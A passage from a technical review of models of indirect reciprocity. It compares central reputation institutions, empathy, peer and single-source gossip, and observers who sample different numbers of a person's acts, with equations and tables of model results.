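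Under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, a justified refusal does not harm the refuser's reputation, so this cascade does not occur. The danger comes from defectors and unconditional cooperators, and strictness helps against both. The table gives the solutions of the same equations. The second column applies to a population of discriminators, the third to a mixture of discriminators and defectors, and the last two to a single unconditional cooperator among discriminators.

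| Institution | Discriminators listed as good | Share of discriminators needed to outearn defectors | Lead over a cooperator, Stern Judging | Lead over a cooperator, Simple Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 96.2% | 21% | 0.21 points | 0.04 points |
| Two, both must approve | 92.6% | 14% | 0.71 points | 0.07 points |
| Two, either is enough | 99.8% | 30% | 0.002 points | 0.002 points |

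The tolerant pair looks best in the second column, and a population of only discriminators would cooperate most under it. But unconditional cooperators then earn almost the same as discriminators, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can exploit them. Under the strict pair, honest people lose their good reputation more often, but discriminators are harder to displace and can take over starting from a smaller minority, which matters more over thousands of generations.

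A two-member institution usually does as well as a larger one. One member wrongly marks down a donor who meant to help a good recipient about 3.9 per cent of the time, but two members both do so only 0.15 per cent of the time, so a third member has almost nothing left to correct. Each extra member of a tolerant institution also gives defectors another chance to be judged good by mistake. Under Scoring or Shunning, a defector's chance of a good reputation rises from 2 per cent with one member to 4 per cent with two and 6 per cent with three.

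An institution with two members sees two of Dana's acts, while a private assessor sees only one, so the two differ in information as well as in agreement. Only the comparison between a single judge and private assessment isolates the effect of agreement. Under Scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation, agreement has no effect, and *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* confirms that reputations there change in the same way under public and private assessment. The tolerant pair's success under Scoring therefore comes from the second observation and a lenient rule for combining the two, not from agreement.

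The results are not very sensitive to the other parameters. Raising b from 5 to 10 widened the range of starting populations that ended in cooperation, wherever such a range existed. Making one type of error much more common than the other changed almost nothing.

### When the first adherent gains

The models so far assume that everybody follows the broadcast. Radzvilavicius and colleagues instead treated adherence as a trait that people copy from each other. They started with 50 discriminators who judged privately, let opinions settle for 100 generations, and then made one player follow the broadcast. Each simulation ran until either everybody or nobody adhered. By chance alone, adherence would spread to everybody in one run out of 50, so they took a higher rate across 2,500 runs as evidence that selection favours adherence. In the main version, the institution's members always judged by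 the broadcast. Results were similar when the members were drawn from the general population, including private assessors.

The adherent's neighbours still judge her by their own opinions. She helps more often than they do if her list contains more good people than a typical neighbour's, and less often if it contains fewer. With b = 5 and c = 1, an extra act of help is worth its cost only if it raises her chance of a good reputation by more than 0.2. The table gives this increase for each norm, calculated from the model's equations, and the share of the population on each list.

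| Norm | Good on a neighbour's private list | Approval gained by helping | Good on a strict pair's list | Good on a tolerant pair's list | First adherent gains under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 50% | 0 | 25% | 75% | the strict pair |
| Simple Standing | 83% | 0.78 | 73% | 96% | the tolerant pair |
| Scoring | 34% | 0.94 | 11% | 56% | the tolerant pair |
| Shunning | 2% | 0.02 | 0.04% | 4% | neither, to speak of |

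Under Stern Judging, half of the neighbours disapprove of an institution's first adherent whatever she does, so she can gain only by helping less. She can refuse three people out of four if she follows a strict list, but must help three out of four if she follows a tolerant one. Helping more while half of her neighbours still think badly of her is what Radzvilavicius and colleagues call a double cost. The first adherent of a strict institution therefore does well because she gives less. The benefits of agreement come later, when adherents begin to meet each other.

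We can calculate how much later. Let f be the share of adherents in the population, and let A and P be the shares of adherents and of private assessors whom the institution lists as good. Under Stern Judging the model's condition for adherence to spread simplifies to

bf(A − P) > c(G − ½).

The left side is the extra help adherents receive from one another, and the right side is the extra help they give. For a strict pair, the right side is negative at first, so adherence spreads from the start. For a tolerant pair with b = 5 and c = 1, adherence spreads only after about 24 per cent of the population has adopted it. For adherence to spread from a single adherent among 50 players, b/c must be roughly 50. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found the switch at about this value in both their equations and their simulations.

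Generosity is advantageous under Simple Standing because most neighbours think well of most recipients and approve of help. The simulation results matched the table: adherence to a large institution spread among private assessors for all but the strictest thresholds. But under Simple Standing, a strict institution produces the most cooperation once everyone follows it, so nobody may have a reason to be the first to follow the institution that would work best.

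Under Scoring, selection strongly favoured adherence to a tolerant institution but, as expected, neither favoured nor opposed adherence to a single judge. Under Shunning, private assessors think badly of nearly everyone and the first adherent does about as well as her neighbours, so adherence spread about as often as it would by chance.

Real populations also contain people who ignore reputations. Radzvilavicius and colleagues added unconditional cooperators and defectors to their model. Selection often still favoured adherence to the institution, but adherence spread from a single person to the whole population less often, especially where defectors were common. Adherence to a strict Stern Judging institution could spread even when nearly everyone was a defector at the start.

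### Empathy as a substitute

Even without an institution, observers can stop disagreements from hurting people. In the earlier example, Ana marked Dana down for refusing Rui, whom Ana thinks well of. Ana could instead have asked what Dana thinks of Rui. If Dana honestly regards him as bad, her refusal was justified from her point of view. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) calls this empathy and defines E as the probability that an observer judges a donor by the donor's own view of the recipient.

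When empathy is complete (E = 1), the equations of Radzvilavicius and colleagues are the same as those for a single public judge. Under Stern Judging, about 96 per cent of opinions about discriminators are then good, even though there is no institution. Ana and Ben may still disagree about Rui, but neither holds the disagreement against Dana. In the 2019 simulations of 100 players, cooperation ranged from almost none to almost complete as E increased. Stern Judging did best when empathy was high, and Scoring did best when it was low.

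People who already judge with empathy have less to gain from an institution. Under Stern Judging, a strict institution produces only as much cooperation as full empathy does, although under Simple Standing it produces somewhat more. In the adherence simulations, Radzvilavicius and colleagues accordingly found that adherence was unlikely to spread among highly empathetic players under Simple Standing. They compare this to what economists call motivation crowding, where an outside incentive weakens a motive that people already had, although here the existing habit hinders adherence to the institution. Under Shunning, by contrast, adherence to a large, tolerant institution spread only among empathetic players.

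Their account is inconsistent for strict Stern Judging. They write in one passage that selection favours adherence only where empathy is low, but in another that adherence can spread whether or not people are empathetic. The second claim fits the model better, at least for the first adherent. A fully empathetic neighbour excuses any refusal that the donor's own list justifies, so a donor who follows a harsh list can refuse often and keep a good reputation.

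The same loophole makes empathy fragile outside the model. A donor who would rather not help can claim to think badly of everyone she meets. A public list removes this excuse because observers can look up the recipient. Empathy also takes effort, and people guess wrongly about each other's opinions. It also may not spread by imitation. In the 2019 analysis, empathy under Stern Judging grows only if it starts at a high enough level, roughly a quarter with b = 5 and c = 1, and then settles near three quarters. If it starts lower, it disappears. Under Simple Standing, it eventually dies out from any starting level when people's strategies can also change.

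### Why adherence lasts

Once most people follow the institution's judgments, it is hard for one person to stop. Someone who returns to judging for herself will sometimes refuse to help a person she considers bad but the institution lists as good. The institution then gives her a bad reputation, and everyone else refuses to help her. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that adherence was stable against a lone private assessor under strict Stern Judging, under tolerant Scoring, and under Simple Standing and Shunning with either threshold.

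Tolerant Stern Judging is missing from that list, although the paper also says more broadly that adherence is robust whatever the norm. The equations suggest a reason for the omission. If approval from any one of five members is enough for a good reputation, the institution approves of a lone dissenter about 97 per cent of the time. She can refuse half the people she meets and lose almost nothing, so dissent benefits her, which is not the case with only two members.

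These results are usually taken to show that institutions of judgment are stable, but this stability depends little on the institution's accuracy. Suppose a single judge applies Stern Judging with error rate u, there are no execution errors, and a dissenter never misrecords an act. Her opinions of her neighbours still end up evenly split between good and bad. They act on the judge's list and she judges them by her own, so each disagreement about a recipient becomes a disagreement about a donor, just as it does between private assessors. Her own choices then match the judge's list half of the time, so the judge approves of her half of the time and she earns (b − c)/2.

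Adherents earn (b − c)(1 − u), where u is the judge's error rate, so they do better than the dissenter whenever u is below one half, however accurately she observes others. With b = 5 and c = 1, the dissenter earns 2 points, while adherents earn 3.92 at an error rate of 2 per cent and 2.44 at 39 per cent. Defectors can't invade either until the error rate reaches 40 per cent.

So a population can be stuck with a very poor judge. Everyone would gain if they all moved to a better one together, but whoever moves first loses, and in these models people change only one at a time, by copying someone who already earns more. Adherence to a poor judge can therefore be as stable as adherence to a good one, so a high rate of adherence is no evidence that the list is right.

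### How an institution arises, and other omissions

In all of these simulations, the institution already exists when the first adherent appears. Somebody has appointed its members, who watch people and broadcast verdicts that nobody yet uses. Radzvilavicius and colleagues leave the question of how such an institution arises to political science. So does *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, which concentrates on keeping an existing institution funded and honest (a later section covers taxes, bribes and audits). The largest gap in the theory is that the models explain why people would start following an institution's verdicts and continue to do so, but not why anybody would set up the institution.

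The need for a central list also depends on how much people already agree about reputations. *Institutions of public judgment* includes a version with K equal groups, whose members agree with each other about everyone's reputation but may disagree with other groups. Under Stern Judging, a share 1 − u of discriminators have a good reputation within their own group, and half have one in any other group. With five groups that mix freely and u = 0.02, people help in about 60 per cent of encounters. At b = 5 and c = 1 they earn 2.4 points against a lone defector's 2.0, so cooperation holds without any central institution. A society-wide list would raise their earnings to 3.9. If people meet members of each other group only a twentieth as often as members of their own, they already help in 90 per cent of encounters, and the list adds much less. The case for a central institution is therefore strongest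 where members of different groups meet often.

The institution also benefits from the assumptions that everyone hears its broadcasts at no cost, that it is the only broadcaster, and that its members all apply the norm the population already accepts.

The members' errors are also independent, which is why a second member helps. If two members always reached the same verdict, a pair would be no better than a single judge, and the share of discriminators with good reputations under tolerant Scoring would drop from 99.8 per cent back to 34 per cent.

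## Models of agreement through gossip, without an institution

People who judge for themselves can compare opinions afterwards, so gossip does not need a founder as an institution does. Theorists who assume that rapid gossip makes everyone agree usually have not explained how gossip produces agreement or how much of it a population needs.

### Copying a peer or asking one source

*A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) starts from private assessment. Everybody plays the donation game with everybody else, and each person then judges every donor by one of that donor's encounters, picked at random. People then gossip, and they repeat the observation and gossip until reputations settle. They copy each other's strategies only after that.

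In peer gossip, opinions about Dana spread in rounds. In each round, everybody picks a random person and adopts that person's current opinion of Dana. Copying favours neither opinion, so on average the share of people who think well of Dana stays the same. Agreement grows only because two people sometimes copy the same person, which happens with probability 1/N in a population of N. Two people who copy different people are as likely to disagree as before. After T rounds, the remaining share of the original disagreement is (1 − 1/N)^T, or about e^(−τ), where τ = T/N.

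In single-source gossip, one randomly chosen person answers everybody's questions for the whole period. Before settling on an opinion of Dana, each person asks the source with probability s and adopts the answer, or else keeps their own view. Two people are certain to agree if both asked, so a share 1 − s² of the disagreement remains. The two kinds of gossip have the same effect when

τ = −ln(1 − s²).

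Among 100 people, one round of peer gossip produces as much agreement as a 10 per cent chance of asking the source, and 100 rounds produce as much as an 80 per cent chance. Kawakatsu and colleagues note that s² plays the same role in the equations as the empathy E of the earlier model.

### The minimum amount of gossip

Kawakatsu and colleagues derived how much gossip stops defectors from taking over under Stern Judging. First, b/c has to exceed the value that a single public judge would require. Gossip also has to last longer than a critical duration τ*, which without execution errors is

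τ* = ln[ (2 − R/(R − 1/(2(1 − u)))) × R/(R − 1/(1 − 2u)) ],

where R = b/c. With b = 5, c = 1 and u = 0.02, the first factor is 2 − 5/4.490 = 0.886 and the second is 5/3.958 = 1.263. Their product is 1.120, and its logarithm is 0.113. Among 100 people that means about 11 rounds of peer gossip between observations, or a 33 per cent chance of asking a single source.

The table gives the solutions of the model's equations for longer and shorter gossip, in a population of discriminators with one defector.

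| τ | Rounds among 100 people | Matching chance of asking a source | Good opinions of discriminators | Discriminators earn | Lone defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.113 | 11 | 33% | 56% | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 51% | 66% | 2.65 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 94% | 3.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 300 | 97% | 98% | 3.91 | 0.21 |

At the critical duration, gossip "stabilises cooperation" only in the sense that discriminators can just keep defectors out. Discriminators help each other in little more than half of their encounters, and cooperation above 90 per cent takes about seven times as much gossip.

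Less gossip is needed when help is more beneficial. The critical duration is 0.32 at b/c = 2 and 0.05 at b/c = 10, and it reaches zero only if the benefit is infinite. Errors raise it only modestly. At b/c = 5, it is 0.118 when both error rates are 2 per cent and 0.19 when both are 10 per cent. Gossip can't make a population that already consists of defectors cooperate. At τ = 0.4, Kawakatsu and colleagues found that populations of discriminators and of defectors are both stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mix.

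Since τ is the number of rounds divided by the size of the population, larger populations need proportionally more rounds. A village of 100 needs 11 rounds between observations, while a town of 10,000 needs about 1,130. In an infinite population, no finite number of rounds would increase agreement. So peer gossip is a plausible explanation of agreement in small groups but a poor one in cities, at least if people pick whom to copy at random.

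### Mistakes and slant in retelling

Listeners sometimes mishear and speakers sometimes lie, so Kawakatsu and colleagues added a small probability that someone who copies a good opinion of Dana ends up with a bad one, and another for the reverse. They scale these probabilities by population size. For 100 people and no bias, their three settings correspond to error rates of 0.25, 1 and 1.75 per cent in each direction.

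These small error rates matter because each opinion passes through many people. Suppose 90 per cent of a population of 100 think well of Dana, and listeners get 1 per cent of retellings wrong in each direction. Under the model, the expected share falls to 55 per cent after 100 rounds. If the same people had instead asked a single source with the matching 80 per cent probability, and had misheard equally often, the share would be 89 per cent. The two kinds of gossip are therefore equivalent only when everyone passes on opinions accurately. With transmission errors, peer gossip is much worse, because people can mishear in every round rather than only once, when they ask the source.

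Kawakatsu and colleagues found that unbiased errors mean people must gossip for longer under Stern Judging, and raise the lowest b/c at which gossip can be enough. Only the new observations between gossip periods keep reputations tied to what people did.

When errors in gossip mostly turned bad opinions into good ones, the population needed less gossip. A slant towards bad opinions was harmful unless it was strong and errors were more common, in which case the population could need less gossip than if everybody had reported faithfully. People who nearly all pass on the same falsehood soon agree, and under Stern Judging donors earn a good reputation by refusing to help someone everyone regards as bad. Under Simple Standing and Shunning, a negative slant only made it harder to keep defectors out.

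In the model, agreement matters more than truth for keeping defectors out, as it did with a poor central judge. This complicates a common assumption, found in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, that gossip can explain cooperation only if it contains real information. Kawakatsu and colleagues gave everybody the same bias, and they leave for later work the more realistic case in which people favour their own group and slander another.

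### Which norms hold at partial agreement

Gossip is one of several processes that bring opinions into agreement. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) describes them all with two numbers. One is g, the share of opinions that are good. The other, which we call a here, is the probability that Alice thinks well of Bob given that Charlie does. If opinions are independent, a equals g because Charlie's opinion doesn't help predict Alice's, and if assessment is public, a equals 1. Shared observation and gossip produce values in between, and in the gossip model 1 − a = (1 − g)e^(−τ).

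Murase and Hilbe prove that when opinions are independent, no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable, whatever b/c is. A donor then does best either to help everybody or to help nobody, for the same reason that random forgiveness fails. They extend the argument to graded reputations, which had seemed to prevent the collapse. Graded scores may still work when many people watch the same act, because opinions are then no longer independent. The proof also does not rule out mixtures, such as discriminators using Simple Standing alongside unconditional cooperators, but whether these are stable against a wider range of strategies is unknown.

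Once opinions are correlated, two conditions decide whether discriminators are stable. Helping someone the donor regards as good must pay, and helping someone the donor regards as bad must not. Under Stern Judging these reduce to

b/c > 1/((1 − 2u)(2a − 1)).

At b/c = 5 and u = 0.02, a must exceed 0.60, rather than the 0.50 required when opinions are independent. At the critical duration of 0.113, a is exactly 0.60, and Murase and Hilbe confirm that the gossip threshold of Kawakatsu and colleagues holds against any way of acting, not only unconditional cooperation and defection.

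Under Simple Standing, the same conditions set a lower and an upper limit on b/c. The table gives the solutions for both norms at u = 0.02, without execution errors.

| τ | Stern Judging: good opinions | Stern Judging: stable if b/c is | Simple Standing: good opinions | Simple Standing: stable if b/c is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | never stable | 88% | never stable |
| 0.1 | 55% | above 5.6 | 91% | 1.14 to 1.27 |
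| 0.3 | 66% | above 2.1 | 94% | 1.09 to 1.50 |
| 1 | 94% | above 1.09 | 97% | 1.05 to 2.9 |
| 3 | 98% | above 1.04 | 98% | 1.04 to 21 |

Simple Standing produces more cooperation when people gossip little. Its discriminators easily keep defectors out, but above the upper limit unconditional cooperators earn more than the discriminators. At b/c = 5, this weakness disappears only when τ reaches about 1.5, nearly 14 times the gossip that Stern Judging needs. With little gossip, Stern Judging is thus stable but produces mediocre cooperation, while Simple Standing produces a lot of cooperation but is fragile.

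Murase and Hilbe simulated 100 people who all watch every act and never gossip. Under Simple Standing, a was about 0.98, enough for stability at a low b/c. Under Stern Judging, it was only 0.5. Watching the same events is therefore enough to align opinions under a lenient norm, but under a strict norm people also need to talk or share a source.

Murase and Hilbe tested only newcomers who act differently but judge as everyone else does. They note that newcomers who judge differently, in a way that brings more agreement, might be able to invade.

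### Averaging instead of copying

People who hear several opinions can average them instead of adopting just one. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (Mun, Le and Baek, 2024) models this, with opinions and help varying from 0 to 1. Suppose three people rate Dana at 1, 1 and 0.4. If they all weight every opinion equally, they agree on 0.8 after one exchange. If each gives half the weight to their own opinion and half to the group's average, they move to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, then to 0.85, 0.85 and 0.7, halving the disagreement each time. Both methods lead to the average of the original opinions because everyone has the same total influence.

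Mun and colleagues then alternated averaging with ordinary observation in populations where everyone followed one of the leading eight norms. Full cooperation survived small errors only under L1, L3 (Simple Standing), L4 and L7, the four norms that approve of a good donor who helps a bad recipient. In their model without averaging, opinions settle at 0.65 under L2, 0.62 under L5, 0.5 under Stern Judging and 0 under L8. Averaging only makes opinions reach those values faster.

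Stern Judging does badly here even though everyone agrees, because ratings are graded. Averaging turns a few people's firm mistakes into mild doubt shared by everyone, and the norm penalises donors who act on that doubt. Its continuous version rates a donor at 1 − y − z + 2yz, where y is the amount of help and z the recipient's rating. If everybody stands at 0.9, a discriminator gives 0.9 of the full help and earns a rating of 0.82. The shortfall has grown from 0.10 to 0.18, and it keeps growing. Under public assessment with yes-or-no opinions, by contrast, a donor who follows the shared list is fully justified whether the recipient is listed as good or bad.

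Averaging also removes the penalty for judging badly. Mun and colleagues introduced a few newcomers who assessed others slightly differently. Without averaging, these newcomers earned less than everyone else under L1, L3 and L4 whenever b exceeded c, because they acted on their odd opinions. With averaging, the majority's opinions outweighed theirs, so they acted like everyone else and earned the same. Simulations of 50 players, including five newcomers, gave the same results under Simple Standing. Newcomers who helped less still earned less. Careless judges could therefore become common by chance, until the average was no longer worth following. The model covers only small differences in judging and doesn't extend to that stage.

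### Learning agents on a changing network

In these models anyone can talk to anyone. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, limit gossip to neighbours and let the neighbourhoods change. The agents are not language models. They learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, through deep Q-learning. Each agent keeps a number between −1 and 1 for every other agent and raises or lowers it by a fixed rule after seeing what the other did. They gossip by averaging their numbers with those of all agents within a set distance. A distance of zero means no gossip, and an unlimited distance means that every agent hears every other.

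In one game, 15 agents sat at three tables of five and played a prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent earns one more point by defecting, whatever the others do. The program reshuffled the agents among the tables every round. The agents learned to defect when they had no reputations, but cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds when they did. How far gossip spread made little difference. Wu and Silva suggest this was because reshuffling let agents observe most of the others directly within a few rounds.

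A simpler explanation for the result is that Wu and Silva add an agent's reputation directly to its reward. Among cooperators, a steady cooperator gets 2 points from the game and 1 from its reputation, while a steady defector gets 3 from the game and loses 1 for its reputation. The cooperator therefore scores higher even if no agent ever treats another differently because of what it has heard. Even in the runs without gossip, the reputation added to the reward is an average of all agents' opinions. The result is therefore weak evidence that gossip sustains indirect reciprocity, in which a good reputation benefits an agent only by leading others to help it.

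In the other game, Harvest, ten agents move around a field collecting apples, which regrow only where some remain. They can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. Agents who see another strip a patch bare pass their low opinion of it to whichever agents they come near next, so here the agents' own movements determine who hears whom. Each agent ended up collecting about 50 apples per episode without reputations and more than 110 with them. Wider gossip brought larger and more sustainable harvests, and agents aimed the beam more accurately at those with bad reputations.

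But the harvest was also shared less equally when every agent heard every opinion. Wu and Silva suggest that all the neighbours of an agent with a bad reputation then knew about it, so others kept taking the agent out of play and it had little chance to recover. Gossip among neighbours kept most of the gains without making the harvest less equal. It is unclear whether the changing network itself helped, since neither game has a version with a fixed network. All the agents also report their opinions truthfully.

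### Gossip that divides a population

People don't weigh everyone's opinion equally, and this can stop gossip from producing agreement. *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2024) simulated populations whose members could rely first on their own past experience with someone or first on what others in their network said. They could also consider only their friends' opinions, or their enemies' as well.

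When people put public information first and took account of both friends and enemies, the population went through cycles of polarization. Cooperation rose to a high level, defectors invaded, and the population fragmented. Putting private experience first reduced the polarization and the invasions but kept cooperation low. Populations became both prosperous and stable only when their members listened to friends alone and followed their own experience or their friends' advice.

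These cycles are a problem for the idea that more public information always helps. In the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, longer gossip always increases agreement if people pass on opinions faithfully, because everyone draws on the same pool. Cavaliere and colleagues let social ties affect which opinions count, and relying on others' views can then lead to division. The success of friend-focused gossip fits Wu and Silva's finding that local gossip had the fewest drawbacks, although the two models have little else in common.

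### Whether gossip avoids a central judge

Complete agreement through peer gossip means that everybody holds one person's opinion, just as it does when everybody asks a single source. This happens even though nobody holds an office and everybody's opinion can spread, because each act of copying discards an opinion. If we trace opinions of Dana back to the people who first formed them, only about 15 of the original 100 survive after 11 rounds, the minimum under Stern Judging. On average, only one is left after about 200 rounds.

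Mistakes therefore don't cancel out. If 90 per cent of people start with a good opinion of Dana and everyone passes opinions on accurately for long enough, the whole group ends up thinking well of her 90 per cent of the time and badly of her 10 per cent of the time. Relying on one randomly chosen source gives the same odds, but under peer gossip a different person's opinion prevails for each subject, and nobody knows whose. This leaves no position that someone could take over to control reputations, but it also leaves Dana with nobody to appeal to. Averaging uses everyone's judgment, but in a group of 100, it takes 9,900 messages about each person for everyone to hear from everyone else directly. Someone who collected the opinions and sent back the average would need only about 200 messages, but would effectively be an institution.

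Any stubborn liar can distort peer gossip, whereas only the source can distort single-source gossip, though to a greater extent. Suppose one person tells everyone who asks that Dana is bad, never changes her mind, and is always believed. In peer gossip, the share of people who end up believing her is 1 − e^(−τ), which is 11 per cent at the minimum duration and 63 per cent at τ = 1. A larger population offers no protection, because it needs more rounds to reach the same τ. In single-source gossip, a liar who happens to be the source reaches 33 and 80 per cent of people at the matching levels of consultation, and a liar who isn't the source reaches nobody. Kawakatsu and colleagues choose the source at random in each period, which limits the damage. Anyone with something to hide would have much more reason to target a permanent source.

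Kawakatsu and colleagues cite models in which dishonest gossipers sometimes do better than honest ones, to the detriment of cooperation. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* lists possible dishonesty among the main open questions in research on reputation.

A single source also requires much less talk than peer gossip. At the minimum, 100 people pass on about 1,130 opinions of Dana through peer gossip but ask a source only 33 times. For a town of 10,000, the figures are 11.3 million and 3,300 for each person under discussion. Peer gossip needs half as many exchanges if people copy one at a time, as in Murase and Hilbe's simulations, instead of all at once. None of the evolutionary models reduces anyone's payoff for talking. If talking took time, a large population would have a strong reason to rely on a few well-known sources.

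Individual incentives can also favour relying on a single source. Single-source gossip and empathy are equivalent only when everybody behaves alike, so the equivalence does not support Kawakatsu and colleagues' inference that such gossip can evolve under the same conditions as empathy. Someone who begins to ask the source changes how she acts as well as how she judges. If nobody else asks, she gains nothing, since her opinions match other people's no better than before. Once others do ask, the model's equations imply that asking more often than they do improves her standing by enough to outweigh the extra help she gives. As long as asking is free, people then gain by asking more and more, until the source decides everyone's reputation.

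## Models in which some assessors observe more than others

In the models so far, private assessors all see the same amount of one another. Real observers differ in how much they see. A shopkeeper sees more of a street than a visitor does, and a computer system that keeps a log may record more than either of them sees. If such a system judged everyone, its verdicts would reach people who had seen very little themselves.

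### An illustration

The example in this subsection is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose Dana acts well 80 per cent of the time, whoever she meets. An observer looks at M of her acts, each picked independently, and calls her good if at least half of them were good. The table compares pairs of observers.

| One observer sees | The other sees | They disagree about Dana |
|---|---|---|
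| 1 act | 1 act | 32% of the time |
| 1 act | 2 acts | 22% |
| 1 act | 25 acts | 20% |
| 2 acts | 2 acts | 8% |
| 2 acts | 25 acts | 4% |
| 25 acts | 25 acts | under 0.1% |

If the two observers call Dana bad with probabilities e₁ and e₂, they disagree with probability e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂. When the better-informed observer's e₂ falls to zero, they still disagree with probability e₁. Someone who judges Dana by one act sees her behave badly one time in five, and nothing another observer does in private can change that. If one observer sees 25 acts instead of 1 while the other still sees only 1, disagreement falls only from 32% to 20%.

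Most of the improvement comes with the second act, because one good act in two is enough for a good verdict. More observation helps only when a person's conduct is clearly on one side of the threshold. If Dana acted well half of the time, two observers who each saw 25 acts would disagree about her 50 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for two observers who each saw two acts.

### Look twice, forgive once

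Dana's conduct is fixed in this example, but in a population it depends on what she thinks of the people she meets, so observers' mistakes affect the conduct they later observe. Michel-Mata and colleagues model this feedback under private assessment. In their model, an observer calls a person good if at least a share q of M sampled acts are good. The formula is the same as for an institution with Q members, except that one person's M observations replace the members' separate votes.

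Cooperation collapses under Stern Judging when assessors base each verdict on one observation, as earlier models found. The rule "look twice, forgive once" prevents this by having assessors observe two acts and accept the person if either was good. The table gives the solutions of the model's equations under Stern Judging for a population of discriminators with one defector, at b = 5, c = 1 and error rates of 2 per cent.

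| Rule for a good reputation | Good opinions of discriminators | Good opinions of the defector | Discriminators earn | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one act seen is good | 50% | 50% | 1.96 | 2.45 |
| Both of two acts are good | 32% | 45% | 1.25 | 2.22 |
| Either of two acts is good | 99.8% | 4.3% | 3.91 | 0.21 |

Michel-Mata and colleagues found that strict discriminators, who observe several of a person's acts and forgive no bad one, do worse against unconditional strategies than discriminators who observe a single act. This holds under all four norms and for any number of observed acts from two up. Each additional observation is another chance to see an isolated bad act, which is enough for a strict discriminator to judge the person bad. Strict discriminators therefore think badly of more people and refuse to cooperate with them, which gives other observers more to disapprove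 of.

Forgiveness reverses the feedback. A discriminator now loses standing only if an observer happens to pick two bad acts. This is rare as long as most people help each other, so they keep doing so. Nearly all of a defector's acts look bad, so checking a second one rarely preserves her standing.

The paper reports cooperation above 99.8 per cent for this rule under each of the four norms. Michel-Mata and colleagues calculate this figure from reputations alone, so it measures how often people intend to help. Because 2 per cent of intended help fails, people help in about 97.8 per cent of encounters. This is as good as the best institutions in the earlier models, and it requires no broadcast, gossip or empathy. If everybody can see two acts by everybody else, the case for a central judge is much weaker.

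However, defection also remains stable, so the outcome depends on the population's initial mix of strategies. Under Stern Judging, a few people who look twice and forgive once cannot invade a population of defectors, some of whom have good reputations and receive help without returning it.

Discriminators also have only a very small advantage over unconditional cooperators. According to the same equations, discriminators earn 3.913 points and a lone unconditional cooperator earns 3.912. That difference is enough to keep unconditional cooperators from spreading in the infinitely large population that Michel-Mata and colleagues assume, but in a village of 50 they could become common by chance and allow defectors to invade. A player who helps at random, with a probability between 80 and 100 per cent, can invade the forgiving rule even in the infinite population, at least under Scoring. A mixture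 of forgiving and strict two-act observers resists such players, because the strict minority punishes them more often.

The forgiving rule still sustains cooperation when observers use different norms, a case that earlier models of private assessment mostly left out. Michel-Mata and colleagues let part of the population use Scoring and the rest Stern Judging, and in one version nobody ever changed norms. Two-act discriminators still prevailed from a substantial share of starting points, and populations made up only of discriminators cooperated more than 97.5 per cent of the time. The two norms rarely disagree in a cooperative population, because both approve of helping a good person and disapprove of refusing one, and observers see little else.

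### Why well-informed observers can lose to coarser ones

Michel-Mata and colleagues tested whether using more information gives people an advantage. They fixed q, made information free, and let people copy each other's M, which ranged from 2 to 10. The population generally settled on the lowest value available, and occasionally on a mixture of the two lowest. Larger values evolved only when errors were very frequent or help was very valuable.

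We can see why by putting one four-act observer among two-act observers, all using Scoring and all requiring half of the acts to be good. The two-act observers think badly of a neighbour only when both acts they happen to pick are bad, which is true for about one neighbour in 600. The four-act observer has to see at least three bad acts, so she thinks badly of only one in 3,800. Her judgements are more accurate, because all these neighbours are discriminators who mean well, but they also lead her to help slightly more often than her neighbours do. The extra help lowers her payoff by 0.0014 points per round, and her neighbours notice so little of it that her reputation improves by only 0.0001, which is worth 0.0005 points at b = 5. She would come out ahead only if b/c were above about 13.

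The coarser observer also does better in the reverse case. A two-act observer among four-act observers refuses to help slightly more often than they do, but they overlook each refusal because they see it alongside several good acts. She benefits from helping less while keeping her good reputation. Well-informed observers therefore cooperate very well with each other but are too forgiving towards people who know less.

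All these differences are around a thousandth of a point, and the objection about luck applies to them too. The model gives a reason why people might not use all the information they have, but at low error rates this pressure is weak and easily outweighed. Michel-Mata and colleagues cite experiments in which people waste information they get from others. This fits the model, though people may waste it for other reasons.

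Under both Scoring and Stern Judging, discriminators took over from a wider range of starting points when everyone made more than two observations, which is better for the population. But each observer does best by making two, so people who choose for themselves go back to two, and the range narrows.

When q and M evolve together, unequal observation can be a stable outcome. Michel-Mata and colleagues modelled people under Scoring who could observe either two acts or a larger number (four, six or eight). "Look twice, forgive once" usually survived alongside stricter observers who used the larger number. This mixture can resist unconditional strategies, which the stricter observers cannot do on their own, and it keeps cooperation above 99.5 per cent.

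### One-act observers among well-informed ones

In all of these contests over M, everybody sees at least two acts. People who can see only one are more troubling, because one-act judgments caused the original fall in cooperation. The paper does not report a contest that includes them, but its equations cover the case. The table gives the equations' solutions for discriminators who use Stern Judging, when some see 25 acts per verdict and the rest see one. Those who see 25 require at least half of the acts to be good, and everybody starts with a good reputation.

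| Share who see 25 acts | Their good opinions of each other | Their good opinions of one-act observers | They earn | One-act observers earn | A lone defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.45 |
| 50% | 99% | 48% | 2.93 | 1.92 | 1.24 |
| All but one person | nearly 100% | 46% | 3.92 | 1.77 | nearly 0 |

In every row, one-act observers think well of exactly half of the people they judge, whoever those people are. Having well-informed neighbours does not help them. When they misjudge a recipient, they also misjudge the next donor, however sensibly that donor behaved.

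The first row is perhaps more surprising, because even the well-informed observers cannot agree about one another when a quarter of the population sees 25 acts. They mostly watch one-act observers and the people who deal with them, and this conduct looks random by the well-informed observers' own lists. Seeing 25 random acts tells them no more about a person than seeing one, so defectors go undetected and earn the most.

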